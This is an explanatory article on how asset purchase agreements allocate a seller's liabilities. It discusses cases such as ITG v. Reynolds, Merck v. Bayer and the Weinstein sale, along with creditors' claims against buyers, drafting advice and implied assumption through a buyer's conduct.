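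Reynolds was less successful in recovering its legal costs. It had paid $3,235,000 toward Florida's lawyers and other costs, and $7.4 million for the Delaware case. The indemnity covered "Losses", which the agreement defined to include interest and penalties recovered by a third party but not a third party's legal fees. Because the definition listed some items, Will inferred that it excluded others, so Reynolds recovered the interest it had paid Florida but not the fees.

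The Delaware costs fell under an exclusion for "plaintiffs' attorneys' fees and other legal costs" relating to the state settlements. Reynolds argued that this meant the fees of the private lawyers who had represented the states. Will applied the words literally because Reynolds was itself claiming money like a plaintiff. This is hard to reconcile with Will's narrowing of "smoking and health-related" based on its context. Reynolds's reading of the fee exclusion seems about as natural. Reynolds also relied on a separate fee agreement with Florida, but Will would not consider outside documents without first finding an ambiguity.

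Bloomberg Law's *ITG Says Delaware Court Rewrote Deal Over Four Reynolds Brands* (2025) reports that ITG's lawyer told the Delaware Supreme Court on December 3, 2025, that the award was a "windfall". All five justices affirmed the award on December 15. Their short order, *ITG Brands, LLC v. Reynolds American Inc* (2025), adopts the reasons in Will's 2022, 2023 and 2025 opinions and adds none of its own.

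Mealey's *$276M Award In R.J. Reynolds' Favor For Brand Sale Affirmed* (2025) reports an affirmed award of about $276 million, which would fit adding one more year's payment. The annual payments continue, and Jones Day (2025), which represented Reynolds, puts them at roughly $27 million a year.

The settling companies share one total payment, so others had paid what Reynolds saved. Philip Morris had tried to join the Delaware case to recover that money, but Will ruled in 2024 that it had applied too late. In February 2026, Philip Morris sued Reynolds for unjust enrichment of more than $100 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Philip Morris Sues Reynolds for $100 Million Settlement Windfall* (2026). Mealey's *R.J. Reynolds Says $276M Brand Sale Win Not Unfair To Philip Morris* (2026) reports that Reynolds asked the court in April to dismiss the suit, arguing that it was late and relied on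 a theory that had already failed.

### A time limit on indemnity in *Merck v. Bayer*

In ITG's case the indemnity followed the list of assumed liabilities, whereas Merck tried to use an indemnity to change the lists. In 2014 Merck sold Bayer its consumer care business, including Claritin, Coppertone and Dr. Scholl's, for $14.2 billion in a combined purchase of shares and assets. Customers later sued both companies, alleging that asbestos in talc foot powder had caused fatal cancers.

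Bayer had assumed all liabilities of the business except those that Merck retained. Merck had agreed to "absolutely and irrevocably" keep, among other things, product injury claims to the extent that they related to periods before the closing. Under a separate article containing the indemnities, "all liability and indemnification obligations" for the retained product claims would survive until the seventh anniversary of the closing, October 1, 2021.

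Merck told Bayer in January 2021 that it would accept no new claims after the October 1 deadline, and it sued on September 30. Merck argued that the time limit must cover more than the indemnity, because the words "all liability" would otherwise add nothing. It also argued that a specific seven-year limit should prevail over a general promise to keep the claims.

Vice Chancellor Cook dismissed *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Bayer AG* (2023) without a trial. Cook distinguished the money that goes to an injured customer under a judgment or settlement from what a brand's new owner spends when customers sue it even though the old owner must pay them. The lists had allocated the customers' claims permanently, and the indemnity had protected Bayer against its own costs for seven years.

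Suppose that a customer who used the powder in 2005 sues Bayer in 2023 and wins $5 million, after Bayer has spent $400,000 on lawyers. On Merck's reading, Bayer bears all $5.4 million. On Cook's reading, Merck bears the $5 million, and Bayer is probably left with the $400,000 because the indemnity has expired. Bayer could not recover the $5 million under the expired indemnity either, but it could still ask a court to order Merck to perform its promise to bear the claims, because the agreement preserved that remedy separately.

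Cook gave several reasons for this reading. "Absolutely" and "irrevocably" are hard to reconcile with an end date. The clause in which Merck retained the claims would have been the natural place to mention the time limit if it applied, but that clause mentioned the indemnity article only to preserve Bayer's rights under it. The previous sentence of the agreement also used "all liability", about the seller's statements about the business, and there it could only mean liability between the two companies. It would be odd for the meaning to change in the next sentence.

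The biggest gap in Merck's argument was that nothing in the agreement transferred the claims to Bayer, even if Merck's own duty had ended. The two companies could not cancel the claims either, because the claims belonged to customers who had signed nothing. At the closing, Bayer signed an assumption agreement for the liabilities it took on, in which Merck acknowledged that Bayer was assuming no others except as the main agreement expressly provided. The parties had prepared no such document for 2021. The price clause also listed the liabilities Bayer assumed as part of the price, and it did not mention the talc claims.

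Merck's reading made little commercial sense to Cook either. Under it, Merck would have controlled the defense of the claims for seven years without consulting Bayer, and would have had a reason to drag them out until liability passed to Bayer. Merck pointed to the companies' conduct since the sale, including its own handling of the claims for seven years. Cook had found no ambiguity and so did not need that evidence. Cook also thought talks held six years after signing would reveal little about what the parties had meant.

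Merck also wanted back the $6 million it had spent on talc claims before their cost reached the indemnity's $25 million threshold. Cook refused because the threshold limited what Bayer could claim from Merck under the indemnity and did not apply to claims Merck had kept.

The same reasoning can bind a buyer. Cook relied partly on *Alexander & Baldwin v. C&H Sugar*, a 2009 federal decision in California, in which a buyer had assumed liabilities and had also promised to indemnify the seller for two years. When the two years ended, the buyer claimed it was no longer responsible for the liabilities, and the court disagreed. In November 2023, the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed Cook's ruling in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Bayer AG* for the reasons he had given.

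### The Weinstein Company's film investors

In the dispute over The Weinstein Company, a film studio, creditors, rather than a seller like Reynolds or Merck, tried to place a liability on the buyer. The studio filed for bankruptcy on March 19, 2018, after many allegations of sexual misconduct against its co-founder Harvey Weinstein. That day it agreed to sell nearly all its assets to the company now known as Spyglass. The sale closed in July for $287 million.

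A group of investors had helped pay for films under twelve sets of agreements in return for a share of any profits, but they owned no rights in the films. In January 2019 they asked Spyglass for their share under one of the agreements, and Spyglass refused. In *In re Weinstein Company Holdings LLC*, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit had to decide whether Spyglass had bought the agreements and taken on the Weinstein Company's duty to pay.

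The paperwork seemed at first to favour the investors. Spyglass could choose which contracts to take until November 2018, almost four months after the closing. In May the studio had filed a list, more than 2,000 pages long, of contracts that Spyglass might take, and it included all the investment agreements. The studio tried to remove eight of these agreements in June, and Spyglass listed nine as excluded in November. Spyglass conceded that one had never been removed from the list.

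Ambro (2021) nevertheless ruled for Spyglass in *In re Weinstein Company Holdings LLC*. The asset purchase agreement let Spyglass choose from a list of "all executory Contracts". In bankruptcy law, an executory contract is one under which both sides still have substantial duties to perform. The investors had already put in their money and accepted that their agreements were not executory. Those agreements therefore did not belong on the list, and Spyglass did not assume them by failing to remove them.

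The investors noted that the studio could update the same list with "any Contracts", without mentioning "executory". Ambro read those words in light of the phrase before them. Other parts of the section dealt with the cost of curing past defaults, which made sense only for executory contracts. The word "assume" also suggested executory contracts, since bankruptcy lawyers use it only for those and the agreement required an interpretation consistent with bankruptcy law.

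An amendment shortly before the closing had narrowed the excluded assets to executory contracts that Spyglass did not take. The investors' agreements were therefore neither chosen nor excluded, and the investors argued that Spyglass must have bought anything not excluded. Ambro admitted that the provision was unclear. But the agreement also provided that, "notwithstanding" anything else, Spyglass assumed only the assumed liabilities, and the agreement excluded all liabilities under any contract that was not an assumed contract. Spyglass therefore did not take on the debts, even though the list of assets was defective.

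The investors' last argument resembles the one that succeeded against ITG. Spyglass had bought the films and assumed liabilities "arising out of the operation of" the assets it bought. Ambro replied that the investors had supplied only money and played no part in making or releasing the films.

That answer is not very convincing beside the ITG ruling. Florida played no part in making cigarettes, yet ITG had to bear payments that depended on cigarette sales, much as the investors' share depended on what the films earned. Three differences help to reconcile the results. First, ITG's clause included "directly or indirectly", and the Spyglass clause did not. Second, Spyglass had an exclusion that matched the investors' contracts exactly, while ITG could find none that fitted the Florida payments. Finally, the Third Circuit required clear language, or an unambiguous sign of intent, before it would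 hold that a buyer had assumed large debts under already performed contracts "with no obvious benefit", while Will asked only what the words of ITG's clause meant. The Third Circuit's requirement reflects the bankruptcy setting, where buyers do not normally want such contracts.

### What drafters can take from the rulings

A liability that both sides know about should have its own clause, and the clause should say what happens if their plan for it fails. ITG agreed to try to join the Florida settlement, and the companies fought for years over what would happen if it did not. They could have added: "Until the buyer joins the settlement, the buyer will reimburse the seller for every payment calculated on the buyer's sales." If they had wanted Reynolds to remain responsible for the payments, they could have listed them as an excluded liability just as briefly.

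Broad phrases such as "arising, directly or indirectly, out of the use of the assets" can make a buyer responsible for payments under contracts it never signed. To avoid this, the buyer can add "but excluding any liability under an agreement that the seller made before the closing, unless this agreement transfers it". A seller should resist that exception if it has promised anyone a share of future sales. It helps both sides to ask whether the amount due would change if the buyer stopped using the assets.

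The rule that the specific prevails over the general is weaker than many drafters assume. It did not help Merck because Cook saw no conflict between a permanent allocation of claims and a temporary indemnity. A drafter who wants a special clause to displace the general ones should write "this clause alone governs liabilities under the state settlements".

A liability does not pass to the buyer just because the seller's indemnity for it expires. A seller that wants the buyer to take over old product claims after seven years needs a second assumption that takes effect on that date, with terms on who controls pending lawsuits and what the buyer gets in return. If only the indemnity is meant to end, the drafter should leave the word "liability" out of the time limit and add that the lists of assumed and excluded liabilities continue to apply. Merck would have had little basis for its case under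 such wording.

The indemnity should also explicitly mention legal fees, both those of outsiders and those that the buyer and seller incur in suing each other. Will held that the promise to "hold harmless" in Reynolds's agreement did not by itself cover legal fees. Those fees, about $10.6 million in total, were small compared with the award, but in the $1.2 million pump dispute, legal fees could exceed the cost of the pump.

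An agreement with long schedules should say how to treat mistakes in them. Spyglass avoided liability under a contract left on a list in error because the agreement limited the list to executory contracts. Without such a limit, a mistaken entry would be strong evidence that the buyer had taken the contract. A drafter can provide that the definitions prevail over the schedules, and that a contract transfers only if it meets the definition and appears on the final schedule.

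Judges applying these rules can still disagree. Bouchard and Will read the same ITG agreement three years apart, and one found two reasonable meanings while the other found only one. The courts of Washington and New York also disagreed about the boiler contract. Anything the negotiators want a judge to know, such as why the buyer is taking certain debts, belongs in the agreement, because a judge who finds the wording clear will not look at anything else.

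## What a creditor can claim from the buyer and from the seller

Florida could leave Reynolds and ITG to argue over the cigarette payments because Reynolds was able to pay. A creditor of a shell seller is in a worse position. It needs to know whether it can sue the buyer directly and, if not, how much it can expect to recover from the seller.

### Suing the buyer on a debt it assumed

Under the old common law, an outsider could not sue on a promise between two other people, which is why Keller had no claim at law against Ashford. American courts have mostly dropped that rule. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a 1981 summary of contract law that American judges often follow, lets an outsider sue if the parties intended to benefit them, and calls such an outsider a third-party beneficiary. Under section 302, an outsider qualifies if a right to sue would carry out the parties' intention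 and either the promised performance will pay a money debt that the seller owes the outsider or the circumstances show that the seller means to give the outsider the benefit.

An assumed supplier bill meets the first condition, but an assumed duty to do something other than pay, such as providing ten years of technical support, does not. A customer owed that support therefore has to prove what the seller intended. A clause stating the seller's intention avoids a dispute over it.

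The right can be very valuable when the original debtor has no money, as in the Illinois Appellate Court's *Crawford v. Belhaven Realty LLC* (2018). Juanita Duke fell several times in an Illinois nursing home and died on July 2, 2006. Nine days later, the home passed from its owner, Guadalupe, to Belhaven Realty, which had bought it from the lender foreclosing on Guadalupe. Belhaven had at first refused to assume any of the home's liabilities, but on June 30 it agreed to assume "any and all" of them, known or unknown, with a few exceptions.

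Duke's estate sued Belhaven and later added Guadalupe. Belhaven asked to leave the case because it had not owned the home when Duke died, and nothing in the record suggests that it mentioned the June 30 letter. Guadalupe was facing federal tax liens, had no money for a defense and never appeared, so the estate won a $1.5 million default judgment. The estate's administrator, Darlene Crawford, obtained the letter by subpoena only in 2012 and then sued Belhaven on it.

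The court rejected Belhaven's argument that a promise made in 2006 could not have been meant for someone who first sued in 2008. A contract need not name its beneficiaries if it defines a class of them and they can be identified by the time performance is due. The letter also excluded the insurance deductibles of two named residents who already had injury claims, which implied that Belhaven had taken the other injury claims. Belhaven further argued that Guadalupe should have formally asked it to take over the defense, but the court found no such condition in the agreement and noted that Belhaven had known about the lawsuit all along. The court sent the case back to the trial court, so the ruling was not yet an order to pay.

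Illinois allows ten years to sue on a written contract, but Crawford had five to sue on the assumption because the letter did not name her and she needed other evidence to show that it covered her. A creditor that suspects an assumption should therefore ask for the closing papers early.

The creditor can claim from the buyer only what the buyer promised. In the Delaware Superior Court's *Bryant, Griffith & Brunson, Inc. v. General Newspapers, Inc.* (1935), an Orlando newspaper owed its advertising agency $13,600 on a note and had promised it commissions for several years. The buyer of the newspaper's assets agreed to pay $93,000 of debts "now due and owing". It paid the note but refused to keep using the agency, which sued for breach of the advertising contract. The agency lost because a promise to pay a fixed sum of existing debt did not cover damages that arose later. Delaware still followed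 the old common-law rule, but the court thought the agency would have lost under the newer one too.

The buyer can also normally use any defense against the creditor that it would have against the seller. For example, if the seller used false accounts to trick the buyer into the purchase, the buyer may be able to escape the assumed debts along with the rest of the deal. Belhaven tried to raise Guadalupe's failure as such a defense, but it could not, because Belhaven had made its promise to the lender and Guadalupe was not a party to the agreement.

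### Clauses that deny rights to outsiders

Most asset purchase agreements include a clause denying rights to anyone who is not a party. Section 302 begins with the words "unless otherwise agreed", so the parties can withhold the right to sue. Judges disagree about whether a general clause near the end of a contract withholds that right when an earlier clause specifically promises to pay outsiders.

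Two rulings on the sale of a Massachusetts hospital reached opposite results on the same contract. The buyer, Steward, had promised to offer jobs to the staff, pay them for at least three months, and be liable for severance if it dismissed them. Apurv Gupta, the chief medical officer, and Victor Munger, the head of human resources, received no offers and lost their jobs when the sale closed in October 2011. According to New England Biz Law Update's *Third-party severance claims allowed by judge* (2012), a bankruptcy judge awarded each of them six months' severance and three months' salary because the specific promise outweighed the contract's boilerplate. The hospital's lawyer welcomed the ruling, saying that otherwise a buyer could make a promise and have it "ignored simply because it benefits a third party".

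A higher court vacated that ruling because the bankruptcy judge had no jurisdiction, and the two executives started again in state court and lost. In *Gupta v. Quincy Med. Ctr., Inc* (2017), the Massachusetts Appeals Court accepted that the parties had meant to benefit the employees but held that the parties had chosen not to let employees sue. The hospital had its own reason to want the promises, because it needed the staff to stay until the sale. The contract also listed who could enforce it on the hospital's behalf, and the list did not include the employees.

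The Third Circuit, which decided the Weinstein case, has been more willing to let outsiders sue. In *Caldwell Trucking PRP v. Rexon Technology Corp*, decided in 2005, the seller in a sale of shares, Pullman, had agreed to assume the pollution liabilities of the company it was selling, notwithstanding anything else in the contract. A group of companies cleaning up a waste site sued Pullman directly, and the court held that this specific assumption overrode the general clause. The judgment was for $1,873,560.08. In a 2008 case about the bankrupt company Safety-Kleen, a federal court in Delaware went further, writing that a buyer that expressly assumes a liability is directly liable for it even if the agreement disclaims outsiders' rights.

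In *Saudi American Bank v. Shaw Group, Inc.* (2009), the Third Circuit quoted that statement but did not need to rely on it alone. The Shaw Group had bought the assets of Stone & Webster, a bankrupt engineering company that owed the bank $6,728,549 on a guarantee. The court thought the clause denying rights to third parties would arguably have blocked the bank's claim if the agreement had stood alone. But the order approving the sale preserved creditors' rights against Shaw under the contracts Shaw took over, so the bank could bring its claim.

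The creditor then lost because the guarantee was for a loan to finance a refinery project in Saudi Arabia, and a schedule listed that project among the excluded assets. The seller had added the schedule after the court approved the agreement, as the agreement allowed. A creditor that checks only the version filed for approval can therefore miss a schedule that defeats its claim.

The Massachusetts approach follows the words of section 302 more closely, while the Safety-Kleen approach seems fairer to a creditor whose debt the buyer took on in exchange for a lower price. Until more courts choose between them, a general clause seriously hinders the creditor's claim but does not always defeat it. The parties can settle the point by exempting holders of assumed promises from the clause, or by stating that it also covers assumed liabilities.

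Even when such a clause works, the seller can still enforce the assumption. The hospital never tried this for its executives, and a shell seller has little reason to pay for such a case. A creditor with an unpaid judgment against the seller may be able to enforce the seller's right against the buyer, as Keller did with Ashford's mortgage promise. The clause should not prevent this, since the creditor would be enforcing the seller's right, not its own.

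### Cancelling an assumption after the closing

Suppose the buyer assumes a debt in June and pays the seller for a release in August. Whether the creditor can still sue the buyer depends on whether its right had vested before the release, meaning that the buyer and seller could no longer change it without the creditor's consent.

From 1884, Illinois treated such rights as vesting immediately. The Illinois Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Olson v. Etheridge* (1997). Four people had sold their shares in a dealership for $350,000, payable in instalments. One of the buyers, Dean Etheridge, later sold half of his shares to August Engelhaupt, who agreed to take on half of Etheridge's debt to the four sellers. In February 1986, Engelhaupt instead paid $83,385 to a bank that Etheridge also owed, and the bank treated this as full payment. The four sellers sued the next month. They had won $159,375.08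 and legal fees from Engelhaupt under the old rule.

The court replaced that rule with section 311 of the *Restatement*, which most states follow. Buyer and seller may change or cancel the promise unless the contract makes it irrevocable. They lose that power if the creditor, before learning of the change, sues on the promise, materially changes its position in justifiable reliance on it, or agrees to it at the buyer's or seller's request. The court sent the case back so that the four could try to prove that their right had vested in time.

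The last of these routes is the cheapest, but it works only if the request comes first. A creditor that writes to the buyer accepting the assumption without being asked may not have vested its rights. It is better for the buyer to send a letter asking the creditor to agree, and for the creditor to countersign it. The court favored section 311 because the creditor has paid nothing for the buyer's promise and still has its claim against the original debtor. That reason is weaker when the debtor is a shell. If a seller that cannot pay its debts releases a solvent buyer for too little money, creditors may be able to attack the release as a fraudulent transfer, since the buyer's promise was one of the seller's assets.

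### Why the seller still owes the debt

An assumption adds the buyer as a debtor without releasing the seller. In *Olson* the creditors could sue both Etheridge and Engelhaupt, though they could collect the debt only once. If a buyer assumes a $100,000 debt to a supplier, pays $60,000 and then fails, the supplier can collect the other $40,000 from the seller.

Only a novation releases the seller from liability, and all three parties must agree to it. A New York State Bar Association form names the creditor, the seller (as debtor) and the assuming buyer as parties and refers to the asset purchase agreement between the seller and the buyer. In one recital the creditor, rather than the seller, delegates the debts, which looks like a mistake that a user should correct. The document should also expressly release the seller, because a creditor can agree that the buyer will pay without agreeing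 to release the seller.

A seller that plans to dissolve should collect these releases before the closing, while the buyer still wants something from the seller. How much a creditor gives up by releasing the seller depends on how much money the seller will have after the sale. If the seller will hold $40 million, the release is a real concession, and the creditor can reasonably ask for security or early payment in return. A creditor of a seller that will be a shell gives up very little and may gain a direct promise from the buyer, which a clause denying rights to third parties cannot defeat.

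### What an indemnity does and does not give the creditor

An indemnity between buyer and seller does not normally let a third party sue the company that gave it. In Caldwell Trucking, the Third Circuit explained that someone who assumes a liability "takes the obligation of the transferor unto himself", while an indemnity ordinarily pays out only after a judgment against the company it protects. The difference mattered to the bank financing the purchase from Pullman, which insisted on an assumption.

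*More than Indemnity?* (Rosenthal, 2009) describes a Pennsylvania case in which the United States tried to have an indemnity treated as an assumption of liability. A company had agreed to provide any cleanup that the law or a judgment required. The federal court refused to let the government sue the company directly, because the contract used the terms "defend" and "hold harmless" rather than words such as "assume" and "become liable for". The drafter's choice of verb can thus largely determine whether a creditor has a direct claim.

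Conversely, a creditor's right to sue the buyer does not settle which company finally pays. The New York Court of Appeals made this point in *Grant-Howard Associates v. General Housewares Corp* (1984), the ruling on contingent liabilities that readers of the boiler contract later disagreed about. Holt Howard, an importer of housewares, sold nearly all its assets to General Housewares in 1969 for shares in the buyer and dissolved nine days after the closing. In 1974 Stephanie Pohl was allegedly injured after drinking juice from a ceramic pitcher that Holt Howard had sold in 1967. She sued Holt Howard and its shareholders in one action and General Housewares in another.

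Holt Howard and its shareholders then asked for a ruling that General Housewares had to reimburse them. The lower courts agreed, reasoning that the buyer was a successor and so had assumed the liability as a matter of law. The Court of Appeals reversed. Successor liability exists so that an injured customer has someone to collect from, and Pohl could sue the old company, the new one or both, whatever the two companies had agreed. But only their contract determined how they divided the cost between themselves. Under that contract, the buyer assumed liabilities existing at the closing, and Pohl's claim did not yet exist.

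General Housewares had also obtained a personal indemnity from the main shareholders. Anyone buying from a company that is about to dissolve should get a similar indemnity, because the shareholders will have the purchase price. The court left the lower courts to decide what General Housewares could recover on its counterclaims.

Creditors sometimes argue that an indemnity proves that the buyer assumed the liability, since a buyer would hardly need protection from one it did not have. A couple, the Fogels, made this argument in *Fogel v American Intl. Indus. for Clubman* (2017), decided by the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court. American International Industries had bought the Clubman talc brand in 1987, and the Fogels sued over exposure to the talc from 1958 to 1986. The buyer had assumed $1,391,000 of financial liabilities, $3.7 million of bank debt and the seller's contracts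 and licenses, and had refused everything else. The seller and its parent had also promised to indemnify the buyer for claims over products sold before the closing.

The buyer could fairly answer that a careful buyer wants an indemnity even for liabilities it has refused, because courts in some states, including California since 1977, can hold a company that continues a product line liable for the old products regardless of its contract terms. Justice Moulton dismissed the claim that the buyer had assumed the liability, but let the Fogels look for evidence of a de facto merger or mere continuation.

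### What a claim on a shell seller is worth

When the buyer has refused a liability and no exception applies, the creditor has to share the seller's remaining money with the other creditors. The amount depends on the price and on which other debts the buyer assumed.

Suppose a business worth $50 million owes $5 million to a lender with a lien on its assets and $60 million to unsecured creditors. One of the unsecured debts is a promise worth $5 million to its holder. A buyer pays $50 million in cash and assumes nothing. The lender takes its $5 million first, and the other $45 million pays 75 cents on each dollar of unsecured debt. Leaving aside the cost of the sale, the holder of the promise receives $3.75 million.

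Now suppose that the buyer needs the seller's suppliers to keep delivering. It assumes $40 million of the seller's debts to them and pays only $10 million in cash. The business still costs it $50 million, and the suppliers can expect payment in full. After the lender takes $5 million of the cash, $5 million is left for the remaining $20 million of unsecured debts. The holder of the promise gets 25 cents on the dollar, or $1.25 million.

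| Supplier bills assumed | Cash price | Cash left after the lender | Unsecured debts left behind | Paid per dollar | Value of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $45 million | $60 million | 75 cents | $3.75 million |
| $20 million | $30 million | $25 million | $40 million | 62.5 cents | $3.125 million |
| $40 million | $10 million | $5 million | $20 million | 25 cents | $1.25 million |

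Unsecured creditors as a group receive $45 million in each row. Between the first row and the last, $10 million shifts to the suppliers from the other unsecured creditors, including $2.5 million from the holder of the promise. If the buyer assumed $45 million of supplier bills, the cash would cover only the lender, and the promise would be worth nothing. But a holder who persuaded the buyer to list the promise among the assumed liabilities could collect the full $5 million from a solvent buyer.

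Assumed debt can make up much of the price in an asset sale. In a 2016 sale described in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *B&S International Trading Inc. v. Meer Enterprises LLC* (2020), the buyer paid the seller $2 million, paid the seller's secured creditors $3.5 million and assumed about $11 million of the seller's liabilities. About two-thirds of the price therefore went to creditors whose claims the buyer had chosen to assume. A sale at full value is hard for the other creditors to attack for that reason alone, because an insolvent company outside bankruptcy can generally pay some creditors before others.

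If a court finds successor liability, the claim holder could collect from the buyer whatever the seller left unpaid. According to Brighton's *How Free Is Free and Clear*, critics object that in a bankruptcy this means one unsecured creditor is paid in full while others, even secured ones, may not be. A federal appeals court answered in a 1995 pension case that "a second chance is precisely the point" of successor liability, and that buyers who know of a claim can ask for a lower price.

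That answer is incomplete because the other unsecured creditors pay for the discount. If the all-cash buyer expected to be liable on the $5 million promise, it would offer $45 million. The lender would take $5 million, and the other unsecured creditors would share $40 million against debts of $55 million, or about 73 cents on the dollar instead of 75. The holder of the promise would gain $1.25 million, and the other unsecured creditors would lose the same amount.

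A creditor that cannot reach the buyer may recover only part of its debt from the seller. The bank that lost to Shaw had settled with the seller in 2003 for $1 million in cash and an allowed unsecured claim of $2.5 million. Even if the seller paid that claim in full, the bank would recover just over half of the $6.7 million it was owed before interest. A creditor that was promised something other than money must also first prove how much it lost from the breach.

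All these figures assume that the price stays in the selling company until its creditors have been paid. If the seller in the all-cash sale pays the lender and then distributes $45 million to its shareholders, the promise is worth nothing unless someone gets the money back. Creditors can usually recover it from the shareholders as a fraudulent transfer, without proving intent to cheat, because the company was insolvent and received nothing in return. They may also have claims against directors who approved an unlawful distribution and, after a dissolution, against the former owners. If creditors recovered everything, the promise would again be worth $3.75 million, minus legal costs. A buyer that paid the seller a fair price in good faith is usually safe from these claims, but one that paid the shareholders directly is more exposed, since the company then got nothing for its assets. Time limits,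 often about four years for a fraudulent transfer, are a particular problem for promises that fall due long after the sale.

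## When a buyer's payments or statements amount to assumption

A creditor who can expect 25 cents on the dollar from a shell seller has good reason to look at what the buyer has done since closing. If the buyer has paid the seller's old bills or given assurances to the seller's creditors, a court may find that it took on a debt that the agreement does not mention.

### What the creditor has to prove

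The test is whether the buyer's words or conduct show that it intended to pay the seller's debt. New York judges have taken this test from *Ladjevardian v. Laidlaw-Coggeshall*, a 1977 federal decision in which the court conceded that "no precise rule governs" the matter. In *MBIA Ins. Corp. v Countrywide Home Loans, Inc* (2013), Justice Bransten applied it by looking at admissions by the buyer's officers and the sale's effect on the seller's creditors. *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Fiddler and Birch) adds the buyer's awareness of the debt, its continued dealings with the creditor and the creditor's reliance on its conduct. Other judges have considered payments, the buyer's accounts and the price.

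No court gives these kinds of evidence fixed weights. Regular payments on the seller's debt and a clear promise to the creditor are the strongest evidence of assumption, and entries in the buyer's books considerably strengthen either. Public statements are harder to use because they seldom mention a particular debt. Knowledge of the debt, a low price and continued insurance all have explanations other than assumption, so they mainly help to support stronger evidence.

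The creditor also has to show how much the buyer intended to pay. A buyer that pays $5,000 of a supplier's $100,000 bill to get a shipment released has shown only that it intended to pay $5,000. The supplier needs more evidence to collect the other $95,000 from the buyer.

Courts use the term "implied assumption" for two different agreements. In the first, the buyer agrees with the seller, as part of the sale, to pay the debt. The creditor is not a party to that agreement, and a clause denying rights to third parties may block its claim. In the second, the buyer promises the creditor directly that it will pay, often after the sale and to keep the creditor as a supplier. This promise is a new contract, so the clause does not affect it, but the creditor must have given something in return. A creditor with evidence of both agreements should rely on both.

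Many of the decisions concern summary judgment, a ruling a judge can make without a trial when the parties have no genuine dispute about any important fact. A judge who denies the buyer summary judgment has decided only that the evidence could support a finding that the buyer assumed the debt.

### Regular payments and the buyer's books

In *Gabel v. Site Ready Construction*, a Pennsylvania trial court held a buyer liable on March 3, 2026, largely because of its conduct after the sale. According to McNees' *Court enters verdict against purchaser for assumed debt following business acquisition* (2026), Mae Gabel had lent money to a construction business on a promissory note. When the business began to struggle, its owner approached another company, whose head emailed a proposal to "assume current AP and AR" (accounts payable and receivable) and to "work on a payment plan" for Gabel. The two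 sides then signed a bill of sale that no lawyer had drafted. It transferred the business, including its "assets, shares, leases, contracts", for a price of zero.

The buyer gave the former owner a job and paid Gabel interest for about a year. It listed the loan among its own accounts payable and sent her a tax form that companies normally use for contractors' pay. The buyer stopped paying when the former owner left. It argued that it had bought only assets, had agreed only to "work on" a payment plan, and had made payments that depended on the former owner's staying. Judge Gavin found the bill of sale ambiguous, looked at the negotiations and later payments, and concluded that the buyer had meant to acquire the whole business, including the loan. The judge awarded Gabel the principal, interest, late charges and attorney's fees. The buyer has appealed.

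Much of the evidence that the buyer had assumed the debt came from its accounts. A company that pays interest as a favour to a new employee would normally record it as part of that employee's pay, not as its own debt.

Gavin used the buyer's conduct to interpret an unclear document, whereas in other cases conduct takes the place of a missing clause. The two uses can be hard to distinguish. Frantz Ward's *Buyer Beware* describes an Ohio dispute over a service agreement that was listed in neither the excluded assets nor the excluded liabilities. The trial court found that the buyer, Great Lakes, had assumed the agreement through the general terms of the purchase, and it awarded the service company $5,450.44. That finding could equally be described as a reading of the contract or as an inference from what the contract omitted.

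Whether an assumption is called express or implied matters when the contract is clear. Later payments then cannot affect how the judge reads the contract, but the creditor can still offer them as evidence of a separate, implied assumption. In Illinois, the label can also affect how long the creditor has to sue, as Darlene Crawford found in the nursing home case.

In *Mohammadpour v. Thomas*, an older Ohio case, Judge Calabrese (2005) ruled for the creditor because a new company had paid 14 monthly instalments on an old company's debt. Ali Mohammadpour was the accountant of a cleaning company, Industrial Quality Cleaning, which fell behind on its payroll taxes. The Internal Revenue Service recommended that the company pay what it owed and close, and that a new company carry on the work. The owner, James Thomas, set up IQC, which began operating with the old company's equipment, employees and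 customer contracts. IQC paid the instalments to Mohammadpour, who eventually sued for $41,295 of old bills and $3,633.75 of new ones.

IQC argued that its conduct weighed against an implied assumption, because Mohammadpour had testified that the old company's property taxes would go unpaid. The court replied that the old company would no longer have existed when those taxes fell due. It upheld the finding that IQC had impliedly assumed the debt.

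*Mohammadpour* is weaker authority than it looks. The appeals court asked only whether credible evidence supported the trial judge's finding. Thomas was the main shareholder of both companies, and IQC had apparently paid nothing for the assets, so the court also found a de facto merger and a mere continuation. It counted the 14 instalments again as one sign of a de facto merger. An unrelated buyer would probably raise these points against a creditor who cited the case.

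The companies were less closely connected in *Carpenter v. New Age Logistics, L.L.C*, which Judge Moore (2016) considered for another Ohio appeals court. Jack Carpenter serviced machines for Handl-It, a warehousing and manufacturing company that closed in March 2013 owing him more than $20,000. New Age, owned by the son of one of Handl-It's four owners, bought the machines at an independently appraised price and asked Carpenter to keep servicing them. He refused until someone dealt with the old invoices. New Age then sent him 14 cheques over six months, totalling more than $7,300, each marked with the number of a Handl-It invoice.

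Carpenter said New Age had promised to pay everything. Its owner, Garrett Peters, said it had agreed to pay only about $6,500 to keep Carpenter working. New Age had stamped all the old invoices as entered in its accounts payable system. Peters admitted that it intended to pay whatever it entered there, but suggested that the staff might have entered these invoices only to keep a record. The trial judge believed this explanation and gave New Age summary judgment. The appeals court reversed because a judge may not choose between two believable accounts without a trial. It noted that New Age had already paid more than its claimed limit and that nothing in writing recorded such a limit.

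New Age also argued that it had received no consideration for taking on the debt, since Handl-It had already benefited from the work. Ohio courts treat implied assumption as a kind of assignment that requires consideration. Moore found evidence of consideration in Carpenter's continued services, which were hard to replace and which New Age badly needed. This reasoning will often help suppliers, because a buyer usually pays an old bill to get something from the creditor.

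A buyer that pays a few of the seller's creditors does not thereby assume the seller's debts to the rest. In a case before the Ohio First District Court of Appeals (2024), the creditor Health Carousel alleged that the company that reopened a hospital had paid some of the old operator's liabilities and was using the same trade name, but Health Carousel lost without a trial.

### Letters, offers and public statements

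An offer to settle the seller's debt is not a promise to pay it. Judge Deininger (2003) explained why in *Schawk, Inc. v. City Brewing Company, LLC*, a Wisconsin case. A brewery in La Crosse owed Schawk for printing, and its mortgage lender had begun to foreclose. Investors who planned to buy the brewery through a new company, CBC Acquisition, wrote to Schawk offering a reduced sum in exchange for a release. Schawk left the letter's signature line blank and sent back its own statement, which accepted the sum on condition that "City Brewery", the old owner, paid by a certain date.

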